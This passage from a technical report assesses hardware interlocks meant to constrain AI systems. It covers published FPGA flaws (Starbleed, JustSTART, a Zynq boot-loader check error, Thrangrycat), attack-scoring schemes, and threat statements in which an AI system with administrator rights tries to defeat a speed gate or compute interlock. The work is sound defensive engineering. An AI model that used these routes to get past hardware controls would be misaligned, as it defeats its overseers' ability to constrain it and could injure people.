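A treaty can also use the hardware to stop a state from breaking a rule it no longer wants to follow. Such a state can become an overt adversary, keep the accelerators and put thousands of experts to work on them. Once they find a method that works, they can apply it to the whole fleet.

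The fourth use is protecting a company's models from theft. A thief who compromises one accelerator may obtain the whole model, while someone evading a limit on computation may need to compromise thousands.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, but that enforcement needs a tamper-responsive one, which permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets in. Evidence of tampering deters only people who would suffer from being caught, and only if somebody inspects the device. The harm must also develop slowly enough for an inspection to catch it in time, which may be true of a secret two-month training run but not of a robot arm hitting someone.

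An AI system might hide its preparations but have no reason to hide once the attack has succeeded, so it doesn't fit neatly as either a covert or an overt adversary. A cautious buyer should treat it as overt, because the threat of later punishment may not deter it.

Petrie and Aarne want to make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, rather than to achieve perfect security. Their example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations harder through impromptu inspections. The example is poor because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. The principle still makes sense, but anyone who applies it needs some estimate of what an attack would require.

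### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Under Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating product security, evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. A higher total means a more difficult attack.

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | In between | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to devise and carry out the attack | Up to a day: 0 | Up to two weeks: 2; a month: 4; three months: 10 | Over six months: 19 |
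| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Under a day and under 10 samples: 1; under a month and under 100 samples: 4 | At least a month or 100 samples: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | Several kinds of bespoke equipment: 9 |

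Suppose defeating the motor gate takes three weeks, an expert, public information, a few sample gates and specialised equipment. These factors score 4, 6, 0, 4 and 4, for a total of 18. Scores up to 9 count as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and higher scores as beyond high. A gate with this weakness could still pass the lowest three of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability testing. To pass the top level, it must have no successful attack that scores 24 or less.

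A rating can go out of date even if the gate hasn't changed. If the expert publishes a tool that lets a proficient person carry out the same attack in an afternoon with ordinary equipment and unlimited access, the score drops from 18 to 3.

*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the method to devices in protective enclosures. The European Commission had not yet adopted this version when ENISA published it. Evaluators give one score for devising an attack and another for repeating it on a second device, assuming that a different person repeats it from written instructions, and then add the two scores.

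This separation is helpful, but the total counts the repetition only once. A company that wants to defeat 2,000 interlocks would pay once to devise the attack and 2,000 times to repeat it. Both methods give points for the number of samples an attack uses up, but ENISA applies the same multiplier to any number above ten, and Common Criteria applies the same score from 100 upwards. A buyer with many devices should ask for the time and cost of each repetition and multiply each by the number of devices.

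The scores also leave out the attacker's motivation. The Common Criteria manual warns that motivation is difficult to turn into a probability of attack except at the extremes. Evaluators consider it when judging what expertise and resources an attacker might be willing to use. They also ignore weaknesses in the encryption algorithms and check only whether the product implements the algorithms correctly.

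Another difficulty is that evaluators can dismiss an attack as infeasible because of conditions at the site. The manual's example is an attack that needs two weeks of access in a building with regular patrols. That reasoning works well for a bank, but patrols offer no protection if the adversary is the company that pays the guards, so the buyer has to consider the attack again.

The point values are also based on the assumption that time and expertise are scarce. An attack that takes three months and needs experts in several fields scores 18 points on those two factors alone. Neither may be much of an obstacle to an AI system that is competent in all of those fields and can run in many copies at once. For a software adversary, the access factor is probably the most reliable. The manual calls its values "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them.

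### What the FIPS 140-3 levels test

FIPS 140-3 is an American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) defines four security levels and eleven areas of requirements, including physical security, self-tests and key handling. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint American and Canadian programme validates the results. A summary by the testing company atsec (2019) and AMD's guide describe how some of the main requirements become stricter at higher levels.

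| Level | Physical protection | Control over operators | Check on the module's software or firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Separate roles | Any approved integrity check |
| 2 | Opaque covering and tamper evidence | Authentication by role or identity | Digital signature or keyed code |
| 3 | Strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at covers and doors | Authentication by identity | Digital signature |
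| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure | Multi-factor authentication | Digital signature |

At level 3, a module must also either react to abnormal conditions, such as an unusual voltage or temperature, or pass tests outside its normal operating range. At level 4, it must react to these conditions and also protect against faults caused by an attacker.

These levels correspond roughly to covert and overt adversaries. The tamper evidence at level 2 might deter a covert adversary who expects an inspection, while defending against an overt one requires the tamper response that starts at level 3. But a level does not indicate how many hours or dollars an attack would take, so it cannot replace a Common Criteria score, let alone a threat statement.

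The standard is also about protecting secrets. When a level 3 module detects tampering, it immediately erases its unprotected keys and similar data. This suits a device meant to keep secrets, but it does not by itself stop a motor. A level 4 module could still deserve its certificate even if the gate containing it had a badly written rule and there were an unguarded maintenance socket next to it. NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

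Buyers should check whether a certificate has been issued and which version of the standard it refers to. NIST scheduled certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and under the standard, agencies should not base purchases on that list. On 28 November 2026, AMD's Versal, a family of chips that include programmable logic, was still on NIST's list of modules under test, where it had been since August 2025. Modules on the test list are being tested but have not necessarily passed.

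### Case A: 10,000 accelerators

Two invented cases show the difference a threat statement makes. In case A, a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, each with an interlock on its network link. The interlocks divide the accelerators into groups of 500 and block traffic between groups. An AI company owns and runs the building, and a national regulator relies on the interlocks to stop the company from combining the groups for a large training run without permission.

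The number of interlocks the company would have to defeat depends on the size of the training run and how the accelerators communicate. Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days, and that Meta used 16,000 for its largest Llama 3 model. To copy DeepSeek's run, the company would have to join five groups of accelerators. If every accelerator had to reach the others directly, the company would have to defeat about 2,000 interlocks. If a few accelerators in each group could relay traffic for the rest, it would have to defeat far fewer, although the training would probably be slower. The regulator should establish whether such relaying is possible before deciding how many altered interlocks it can tolerate.

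Suppose one person needs one working day to repeat a physical attack on each interlock. Twenty employees would need 100 working days, or about five months, to alter 2,000 of them, and all twenty would have to keep quiet. A state with 1,000 technicians could alter all 10,000 in ten working days. A software flaw shared by all the interlocks would remove most of this labour, so in Case A a remote attack that works on every interlock is much worse than a slow physical one.

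Frequent repairs would help the employees hide tampering. Meta's training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per accelerator, the data centre in Case A would have about five interruptions a day, so a technician working on an open server would not seem unusual.

The threat statement for Case A could read:

The interlocks must withstand any software on the accelerators and their host computers, including an AI system with administrator rights, for as long as the data centre operates. They must also withstand the company that runs the data centre, acting through up to 20 employees with specialised tools, routine access for repairs and six months to work. The company wants to train one model on about 2,000 accelerators from different groups and must hide this from the regulator. One designer or key holder may be helping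 the company, and a supplier may have altered some of the interlocks before delivery. The interlocks need not withstand a state that openly takes over the data centre.

The last sentence excludes the most powerful adversary, and the regulator should put it in writing so that nobody later assumes the interlocks are meant to withstand that adversary. If a treaty relied on the same interlocks to bind a state that might withdraw, the sentence would have to be removed, and evidence of tampering would no longer be enough.

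### Case B: one robot arm

Case B is a single gate between an AI system and a robot arm in a university laboratory. The AI system plans experiments and sends motion commands. The gate blocks any command that would move the arm faster than a speed limit or outside a marked area.

The laboratory owns the gate and wants it to work, so this case lacks Case A's main human adversary. But one successful attack is enough to cause an injury, and the attacker doesn't have to work through a large fleet. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so a weekly seal check would not prevent an injury, though it might help explain one afterwards.

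The most likely insider here is impatient, not malicious. A researcher with a deadline may see the speed limit as a nuisance and ask a technician to raise it for the weekend. The threat statement for Case B should include this:

The gate must withstand an AI system that controls every computer in the laboratory except the one that prepares the gate's bitstreams, and that can keep trying for years without having to hide. It must also withstand a visitor who has ten minutes alone with the arm and ordinary hand tools, and a technician who has an hour, knows the wiring and wants the experiments to finish sooner. Each has one gate to defeat. A supplier may have sold the laboratory a counterfeit chip, but is not targeting this laboratory specifically. A sudden stop counts as harm if the arm is holding something dangerous. The gate need not withstand attackers who can open chips, or staff who conspire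 to approve a bad bitstream.

The exception in the first sentence is an assumption the laboratory has to make true, for example by keeping that computer off the network. If the laboratory saves time by having the AI system write the gate's source code, the assumption is already false.

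## Checking that only approved configurations load

A signature on the bitstream keeps a false speed limit out of the motor gate only if the configuration engine rejects files that fail the signature check. Researchers have found several ways to make the engines or boot software of widely used chips accept such files. These attacks all exploited mistakes in when the check ran, what it covered, or whether it ran at all, rather than breaking the encryption or signature algorithms.

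### Starbleed

The best-known of these failures, Starbleed, affects every FPGA in Xilinx's 7-Series and, less completely, the older Virtex-6. In *The Unpatchable Silicon* (April 2020), Ender and colleagues showed that the attack requires only a copy of the encrypted bitstream and access to a configuration port, either JTAG or a parallel port called SelectMAP. Earlier attacks on these chips extracted the key with measuring instruments or lasers. Starbleed makes the chip decrypt the bitstream without extracting the key, so it works whether the owner stored the key in fuses or in battery-backed memory.

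A 7-Series bitstream contains instructions for the engine as well as the circuit, and the authentication code comes near the end. The design error was that the engine carried out the instructions as it decrypted them and checked the code only afterwards. If someone had altered an instruction, the check failed and the chip reset itself. But by then the altered instruction had already copied a piece of the decrypted design to a place that outsiders could read, and the reset did not clear it.

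Each attempt revealed 32 bits and took 7.9 milliseconds. At that rate, Ender and colleagues recovered the whole bitstream of one Kintex-7 chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes. On Virtex-6, two bits of every 32 stayed hidden.

The weakness that lets strangers read the design, which the motor's owner may not mind, also lets an attacker forge bitstreams, because the 7-Series keeps its authentication key inside the encrypted file. Forging is faster when only a small part of the design has to change, such as a speed limit. If many gates share one key, a file forged using one gate will load on all of them, so the company in Case A would have to do the slow part only once for the 2,000 interlocks.

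Ender and colleagues reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. Xilinx confirmed the next day that the flaw existed and could not be patched without changing the silicon. For chips already in use, the researchers suggested two partial defences. One is to obfuscate the design so that a thief struggles to understand it, which is of little use for a gate whose rules are published. The other is to add wiring to the board that cuts the chip's power and erases its battery-backed key when it detects the attack. The gate then cannot load its encrypted bitstream until a technician restores the key, an outage that may be acceptable for a conveyor belt but not for a cooling pump.

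### Was Starbleed overstated?

Xilinx thought the danger was smaller than the researchers suggested. In SecurityWeek's article *Starbleed*, a company spokesperson said that the only proven way to carry out the attack required close physical access, and that anyone with that access posed many other threats. In its advisory, Xilinx compared the attack's complexity to that of known power-measurement attacks and concluded that the attack did not weaken the chips' security.

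The first point is fair. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) quotes Christof Paar, one of the researchers, as saying that attackers could eventually exploit the flaw remotely. The argument is that a microcontroller often loads the FPGA, so anyone who takes over a networked microcontroller also gets access to the configuration port. This is plausible, but the researchers did not demonstrate it. Xilinx's comparison of Starbleed with power-measurement attacks is less convincing. Both require detailed knowledge, but power measurements also require an oscilloscope and often changes to the board, neither of which Starbleed needs.

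A trade press article, Electronic Design's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2020), was also sceptical. It accepted that the attacks were valid but called the flaw "a relatively minor one" compared with others a system may have. It pointed out that a device with no network connection cannot be attacked remotely, and that the microcontroller handling updates may have its own protections. It also argued that a useful change to an FPGA's circuit is harder to design than a change to ordinary software, because the circuit is specific to its board.

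That last argument is weaker for an interlock than for a complicated product. A speed gate, for example, is small, its rule may be public, and its output goes straight to the motor. Ender and colleagues also note that an attacker who replaces the whole bitstream does not have to understand the old one.

How much Starbleed matters therefore depends on the threat statement. The visitor in Case B has ten minutes, which is not long enough to decrypt a Kintex-7 bitstream from scratch. The AI system in the same laboratory has years, and it does not need physical access if any computer it controls is connected to the gate's configuration port. A buyer can still use a 7-Series chip as a gate if nothing untrusted can reach that port or the memory holding the bitstream. The security then comes entirely from the cabinet and the wiring, because the chip's bitstream encryption can't be relied on.

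### The Zynq-7000

The Zynq-7000 combines 7-Series fabric with two processor cores. In its Starbleed advisory, Xilinx described this chip as resistant because it authenticates files during start-up. Ravi, Jati and Bhasin (2024), in *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot*, found a way around that authentication.

When a Zynq-7000 starts, permanent code in the chip checks a small program called the first-stage boot loader. The loader then checks everything else, including the bitstream for the fabric. Xilinx supplied the loader as open-source software, and for more than ten years it contained a simple mistake. The loader read a table of the boot files from external memory, then read the table again along with its signature. It verified the second copy but used the first. An attacker who could make the memory return different data on the two reads could make the loader verify a genuine table but use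 a false one.

Ravi and colleagues could then run their own program on the processor and use it to carry out Starbleed against the fabric. This was slow because the chip had to restart after every 32 bits. They give a rate of 32 bits per second and estimate 46 days for a 3.85-megabyte bitstream, but at that rate it would take 11 to 12 days.

For the demonstration, Ravi and colleagues built a device that switched between two memory cards, but the loader stopped working after the switch, so they had to modify it slightly. A real attacker could not do this, because the loader is itself encrypted and signed. The researchers believe that specialised hardware would remove the need for the change. Xilinx confirmed the flaw, but it is uncertain how much work a complete attack would take.

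AMD replied that this was a physical attack and that the device "was not designed to be resistant to ...". This is an odd defence, since secure boot exists largely because someone might tamper with the memory outside the chip.

Ravi and colleagues reported the flaw on 8 March 2022, and Xilinx published a corrected loader on 25 March. The researchers also checked whether the permanent start-up code, which no software update can change, made the same mistake. They could not read that code, so they counted the blocks of data it fetched from the memory card. It fetched 230, the number needed to read the loader and its signature once. A double read, which would have indicated the same mistake, would have taken about 455.

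The corrected loader protects only devices whose owners have installed it. Each owner has to build it into a new boot image, sign the image and load it onto every device. An owner who bought Zynq-7000 chips because the advisory called them resistant may not know to do this.

### JustSTART

Xilinx redesigned its bitstream protection for the next generation of chips, UltraScale and UltraScale+, adding public-key signatures and a checksum that the engine verifies repeatedly during decryption. In 2020, Ender and colleagues could not make Starbleed work on these chips. *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022) then described four attacks on them, including a new version of Starbleed. All four require settings that Xilinx does not recommend. Customers who follow its recommendations are therefore safe from these attacks, but the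 chips have many settings and people often get them wrong.

JustSTART (CVE-2023-20570), which Ender and colleagues published in February 2024, is more serious because it works on chips whose owners have burned the fuse that requires signatures. It affects all UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs. The attacker needs to be able to change the stored bitstream or load one through a configuration port, and can then run any unencrypted circuit, including one with no speed limit.

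These chips check the signature before they decrypt anything, which avoids the mistake behind Starbleed. However, a whole bitstream is too big for the engine's buffers, so the engine stores the unchecked circuit in the fabric until the check. The instruction that begins the check is in a part of the file the signature does not cover. Ender and colleagues found that the engine could start the stored circuit without checking it.

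According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), a device is vulnerable if it uses RSA signatures without enforcing encryption of the bitstream. The remedy is to burn the fuse that makes the chip refuse unencrypted files. This works because the step that begins the signature check also begins decryption, so if an attacker skips it, the circuit in the fabric stays encrypted and cannot run. Ender and colleagues tried to extend the attack to encrypted files and failed.

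AMD adds that if the design is not confidential, the owner doesn't need to take special care of the encryption key. The owner of a gate with public rules could therefore safely publish the key with the source code, but only if the chip also enforces signatures. If it enforces encryption alone, anyone who knows the shared key can make a file that the chip will accept. Ender and colleagues likewise conclude that an owner must enforce encryption and signatures together to stop both Starbleed and JustSTART.

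Some owners will be exposed even though they followed good advice. Ender and colleagues cite American defence guidance from 2022 that recommends only authentication against an adversary who swaps the bitstream, and a Xilinx application note that discusses signing files without encrypting them. An open-source interlock is a natural candidate for signing without encryption. To repair one, a technician has to load a key, supply an encrypted and signed version of the file, and then burn the fuse. If the technician burns the fuse before the new file is ready, the gate will not start.

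### Finding flaws by automated testing

Ender and colleagues found JustSTART by fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of altered inputs and recording anything unexpected. They applied this routine software-testing method to a finished chip whose internal design they could not see. Their program generated bitstreams, loaded them into ordinary development boards and read the engine's registers after each attempt.

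The researchers wrote 71 of these tests and ran about 83 million cases in roughly two weeks. The simplest test that found JustSTART took 17 hours. It tried 32,768 variations on a file with an invalid signature, and the chip reported a successful start for two of them. Another test rediscovered Starbleed on fifteen 7-Series boards in about 46 hours, without using knowledge of the original attack.

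This kind of testing is cheap by the standards of chip security. The researchers also released their program as open-source software, so vendors, buyers' laboratories and attackers can now run similar tests. An AI system that can write test programs and has a development board to practise on could probably do so without much difficulty.

Finding no flaws in two weeks of fuzzing would be weak evidence that an engine is sound. The researchers could test at most 2^21 (about two million) bitstreams a day on an UltraScale+ board. At that rate, trying every value of a single 32-bit register would take 2^32 / 2^21 = 2,048 days, and many flaws involve more than one register. The researchers found JustSTART because they set the fuzzer to check for a specific failure, a chip that starts despite a bad signature.

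### When the engine crashes

The tests recorded 1,677 crashes, counting as a crash any result that the researchers had told the program to flag. About three-quarters came from the two searches that rediscovered Starbleed. A few were crashes in the ordinary sense. On both generations of chip, certain values written to an undocumented register made the FPGA stop responding until someone switched the power off and on. Some values also made the chip delete its battery-backed key at the next power cycle.

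An attacker who can load files can already stop a gate by loading a bad one, but a crash could do more harm because a frozen chip, unlike an empty or unpowered one, might hold its output pins at their last values. The tests read the engine's registers and not the pin voltages, so they do not show what a motor would have done. A careful designer has to assume that the pins might keep their values. If the motor runs whenever a certain wire is at 3.3 volts, a gate that freezes with the wire at that voltage could leave the motor running with nothing checking its speed.

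The gate should therefore send a continuous series of pulses instead of a steady permission signal, and a separate circuit should cut the motor's power when the pulses stop or arrive at the wrong rate. The logic that makes the pulses should also depend on the logic that checks the speed. Otherwise, the speed check could fail while the pulses continued.

Recovery from a crash also needs planning. If only a power cycle restarts the chip, somebody has to go to the machine, or the owner has to install a remote power switch, which needs protection too. Even after a power cycle, a gate that accepts only encrypted files would not start if the crash had erased its key. For a gate with a public design, this is a good reason to store the key in fuses, which a crash cannot erase.

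### Why the engine cannot be patched

An FPGA can be reconfigured, but a flaw in the circuit that checks its bitstreams can be permanent. The fabric of an SRAM FPGA is empty at power-on, so a separate circuit has to read the first bitstream and check whether to accept it. On the Xilinx FPGAs discussed here, that circuit is built into the chip at the factory, and a new bitstream changes only the fabric. Burning a fuse can disable a dangerous option, as it does for JustSTART, but it doesn't repair the circuit.

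One way to reduce the problem is to put most of the security in the fabric. *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a design that another group built on the Zynq-7000. The chip first loads a small signed bitstream containing a better decryption engine, which then decrypts and loads the main circuit. If someone finds a flaw in the engine, the owner can replace it.

The fixed hardware still has to verify the first file, and JustSTART is a flaw in that step on UltraScale chips. Ender and colleagues mention the replaceable engine as a design that might use signatures without encryption, which is the vulnerable arrangement. The engine also relies on partial reconfiguration, which a speed gate is better off without. A gate whose design is public doesn't need the secrecy that the extra engine would provide.

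Other chips run part of their security as firmware, which the vendor can update to fix flaws, as happened with the Zynq-7000 loader. Altera says its newer devices have both dedicated security hardware and firmware. But attackers can also target the update mechanism, and the chip has to refuse old versions that still carry a valid signature. Some permanent code also has to check the firmware, and a flaw in that code would be as lasting as Starbleed.

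### Chips still on sale

Chips with these flaws will be on the market for a long time. Fletcher (2024) announced in *AMD FPGAs Stand the Test of Time* that AMD would extend availability of its 7 Series devices through 2040 and its UltraScale+ devices through 2045. AMD still promotes the Virtex-7, a 7 Series device, for its long life. The 7 Series accounted for about 35% of Xilinx's revenue, according to its annual report for 2018, so many of these chips are already in service, and equipment built around them can last for decades.

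| Family | Published flaw | Available through | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Series FPGAs | Starbleed | 2040 | Keep attackers away from the configuration port and stored bitstream, or replace the chip |
| Zynq-7000 | Boot loader checked one copy of a table and used another | 2040 | Install the corrected loader |
| UltraScale+ | JustSTART, and Starbleed under some settings | 2045 | Enforce both encryption and signatures |

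Long availability usually helps safety equipment, because a gate doesn't have to be redesigned and recertified every five years. But it also means that an engineer in 2035 could install a new 7-Series chip that has a flaw the vendor confirmed in 2019. Fletcher's announcement is about supply and doesn't mention security.

A buyer also cannot tell from the name "UltraScale+" whether a chip contains the old engine. Since the 2024 research, AMD has introduced a second generation of Kintex UltraScale+, which it advertises as having authenticated operation and stronger cryptography. AMD should be able to say which engine a particular chip contains.

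Microchip's *Bitstream Encryption and Authentication* describes a device that always encrypts and authenticates its bitstream and accepts no plaintext files. This removes the option that left UltraScale owners exposed. If the customer doesn't supply a key, however, the device uses a default one set at the factory, so the buyer should find out who else can make files with that key.

A vendor with no published flaws does not necessarily have a better engine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, lists 16 studies that worked out how bitstreams encode a circuit. Fourteen of them used AMD chips, and only one used Intel's, the line that Altera now sells. The survey suggests this may be because other vendors offer fewer public tools and less documentation. Flash-based FPGAs, which Electronic Design recommended as an alternative after Starbleed, have also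 had problems. In 2012, two researchers found a way to read the protected design out of one such chip, the ProASIC3, through its JTAG port.

Oesch and colleagues conclude that buyers have to assess FPGA security platform by platform. The Zynq-7000 example suggests that they also need to assess each version of the boot software.

### Post-quantum signatures

The main change in the newest chips is the use of post-quantum signatures. A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA private key from the public key, allowing whoever controls the computer to sign any bitstream. Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that such a computer is not expected to solve efficiently. Quantum attacks are a sensible concern for a gate that may still be running in the 2040s, particularly if nobody can change its engine.

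Altera (2025) announced post-quantum secure boot for its Agilex 5 D-Series in September 2025. A year later, Altera (2026) extended it to the Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 families and said the parts were already shipping. Ivezic (2026), in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs*, identifies the signature scheme as ML-DSA, a US federal standard. Altera also says the devices can receive further security updates through software and firmware, which they may well need because the company has promised to support the Agilex line through 2045.

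ML-DSA would not have prevented any of the failures described above. Starbleed let an attacker use the decrypted data before the check. The Zynq-7000 loader verified a signature correctly, but on the wrong copy of the table. JustSTART skipped the RSA signature check altogether, and an attacker could skip an ML-DSA check in the same way. A new scheme also requires new circuitry or firmware, which outsiders have had less time to examine. No signature scheme stops a person who holds the valid key from approving a bad file.

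Electronic Design's *Post-Quantum Crypto Secures FPGA Boot* (2025) reports that Agilex chips still read their configuration from a separate memory each time they start, so the file still crosses the board and the engine has to check it before loading it. Altera's parts may have a better engine than the ones that failed, but the signature algorithm is not evidence of that.

### Questions for the vendor

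An assessor should ask for written answers about the exact FPGA model used in the gate, not just a general assurance that the FPGAs support secure boot, because several chips in this section support it and still failed.

1. Which published flaws affect this part number and silicon revision? If the answer is "none", is that because the engine is different, or because the vendor recommends certain settings?

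2. Does the engine act on any part of the file before it has authenticated that part? Which parts does the signature leave out, and can anything in them affect whether the check runs?

3. Which protection fuses has the supplier burned on the delivered gates? The assessor should have someone read them on a sample, and then try to load an unsigned file, a file with a bad signature and a signed but unencrypted file on a spare gate. A gate that is meant to enforce both protections should refuse all three.

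4. Which parts of the start-up process are permanent, and which can the vendor update? If the vendor has replaced a faulty boot loader, will the chip refuse the old one?

5. Who outside the company has tested the engine on finished chips, for how long, and what were they looking for? AMD offers a longer paper on JustSTART only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. An assessor should sign if necessary, but a regulator who has to justify its decision publicly may need permission to quote from it.

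6. What can the output pins do if the engine freezes or loses its key? A supplier who has tested this should be able to show a recording of the pins and of the motor stopping.

7. How soon will the vendor tell customers about a new flaw, and for how many years? Ender and colleagues reported JustSTART on 27 February 2023, and AMD's public advisory is dated 13 February 2024. The owner of a gate needs to know what would have protected it during those twelve months.

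## Checking what software can reach the configuration

An AI system trying to run the motor faster has no physical access to the gate, so it can attack the gate only through software and whatever that software controls. A chip that checks signatures correctly may still be at risk if the supervised computer can write to the gate's memory, get a trusted component to change the circuit, or disturb the circuit while it runs. An assessor should trace each of these routes on the actual machine.

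The most obvious route to the configuration is the update service. Owners like to correct a rule without sending a technician, so they have a program that writes new bitstreams to the memory chip the FPGA loads from. Anyone who takes over that program can also write to that chip.

Software can also reach the configuration through a processor on the same chip. Many FPGAs now include ordinary processors, which often manage the fabric. El-Hadedy (2026) points out in *WADJET* that software on a Zynq-7000's processor can reset the fabric, change its clock and load a different configuration. These are normal features, so software can misuse them without exploiting a bug.

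A third route is the internal configuration port, if the designer has connected it. A circuit that shares the gate's chip or power supply may also be able to disturb the gate without changing its configuration.

The command input is a less worrying attack route than it would be in a software gate. A malformed message can sometimes make a program run an attacker's instructions, but a comparator built directly in the fabric runs no instructions, though a bad message might still get past a badly written rule. The gate loses most of this advantage if the designer puts a small processor inside it to interpret messages.

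### Thrangrycat

In the closest precedent, a Cisco security chip checked a machine that could rewrite the chip's configuration. Cisco introduced the chip, called the Trust Anchor module, in 2013 and used it in routers, switches and firewalls to make sure they started only with genuine Cisco software.

In the affected products, the anchor was an FPGA beside the main processor. Red Balloon Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Thrangrycat* (2019) that every other security mechanism in the device depended on this anchor. At power-up, the FPGA loaded its bitstream from its own flash memory chip and checked the first software the processor would run. If the check failed, the FPGA halted and restarted the machine through the processor's reset pin. The motor gate is also a separate FPGA that can stop what it supervises.

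The anchor's bitstream was unencrypted, and nothing protected the flash memory that held it. Red Balloon Security found that an attacker with root privileges, meaning full control of the device's operating system, could alter the bitstream to disable the anchor. The FPGA would then load the altered version at every start. The attacker could also block later updates to the anchor.

*Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley et al., 2019) describes a full bypass of the trust anchor in Cisco's ASR 1001-X router. It concludes that reliable remote attacks were feasible on every anchor built with Xilinx's Spartan-6 FPGAs. The techniques exploited the relatively simple part of the bitstream that sets up the input and output pins. This weakens Electronic Design's argument about Starbleed that an FPGA's circuit is hard to change usefully. It is also another reason for a gate to send pulses instead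 of a steady permission signal, although pulses would not stop someone who replaced the whole bitstream.

Needing root privileges is a weak obstacle here, because the anchor was there to catch tampering with the device's software, and someone with root privileges is well placed to do that tampering. The threat statements for Cases A and B also assume the AI system has this kind of control from the start. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) describes a separate flaw in Cisco's web interface that let a logged-in remote user run commands as root, so an attacker did not need to be near the device. It rates the anchor flaw 6.8 out of 10 for severity.

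Red Balloon reported the flaw to Cisco in November 2018, according to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*. In its advisory, Cisco (2019) blamed an improper check in the code that manages updates to the FPGA. It offered software fixes but no workaround. Most of the fixes reprogram a low-level component that the device needs to operate, and if the reprogramming fails, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Cisco listed more than 100 families of affected products. When it last revised the list, a year after Red Balloon's report, some fixes were not due until the following month. Cisco knew of demonstration code for the ASR 1001-X but of no malicious use.

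Red Balloon thought a software patch probably would not fully fix the problem, because the flaws were in the hardware design. Cisco's account is compatible with this, because correcting the check stops software from writing the file in the known way, but if the FPGA still loads whatever is in its flash memory, another mistake in the update code could have the same result.

Cisco also pointed out that an attack developed for one hardware platform was unlikely to work on another. This somewhat helps the owner of a network with mixed hardware, but not the regulator in Case A if all 10,000 interlocks are the same model.

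### Firmware that did not check the caller

In 2025, AMD published several bulletins about chips that combine processors with programmable logic. These chips run management firmware that performs sensitive jobs for the other processors, such as encrypting data, reading and burning fuses, reading back the logic's configuration and loading a new one.

A processor that requests one of these jobs also supplies a memory address for the data. The firmware can reach memory that the processor cannot, so it should check whether the processor is allowed to use that address. AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* reports that the firmware did not check. A program without access to a protected region could therefore have the firmware read or write there. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* (2025) describes the same mistake in the firmware of the newer Versal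 family.

Arm processors run trusted software in a secure state and everything else in a non-secure state. According to AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025), the third flaw was that the firmware ignored which state a request came from. Non-secure software might therefore have reached secure memory, used the encryption services or switched parts of the chip on and off.

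| Flaw | Products | Severity | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-0038 | Zynq UltraScale+ | Medium (6.6) | Development tools 2017.3 to 2025.1 | Version 2025.2, if the designer turns the check on |
| CVE-2025-0037 | Versal chips, Alveo V70 and V80 cards | Medium (6.6) | Firmware without the patch | Patch to version 2025.2, released 27 February 2026 |
| CVE-2025-48507 | Zynq UltraScale+, Kria modules | High (8.6) | Up to 2025.1 | Version 2025.2, released 20 November 2025 |

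The scores run from 0 to 10. The 6.6 for the first flaw comes from *CVE-2025-0038* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. AMD calculated the 8.6 with a newer version of the scoring system, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

A buyer shouldn't rely much on these scores. AMD's *Incorrect Secure Flag Usage in Versal™ Adaptive SoC Arm® Trusted Firmware* gives a related mistake a score of only 1.0. The mistake made power-management requests from non-secure software appear to come from secure software. That score may be reasonable for most products, but power commands are a greater risk to a gate if stopping it could cause harm. AMD warns that scores may vary with the implementation. None of the bulletins describes anyone replacing a circuit in the fabric. For a gate, the important facts are whether untrusted software runs on the same chip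 and whether it can send requests to the firmware.

The first fix also shows why a version number is weak evidence. Version 2025.2 adds the missing check, but the designer has to enable it and list the memory that each requester may use. The chip's hardware units for restricting memory access are also off by default. For older versions, AMD recommends disabling the affected services where protected memory is a concern. It also recommends blocking untrusted processors from the channel that carries the requests, which is the simplest protection for a gate.

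Owners can fix these flaws by replacing the firmware, unlike Starbleed, which is in fixed circuitry. But the chip stays vulnerable until a fix exists and the owner installs it. AMD released the patch for the Versal flaw 269 days after disclosing the flaw on 3 June 2025. Firmware of this size also tends to produce further flaws. AMD's *Design Advisory for Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC* (2024) reported a possible buffer overflow in the chip's trusted firmware, which researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg had found by fuzzing. Someone who builds a gate on such a chip will have to patch its firmware for years, whereas a small FPGA with no built-in processors has no services of this kind to patch.

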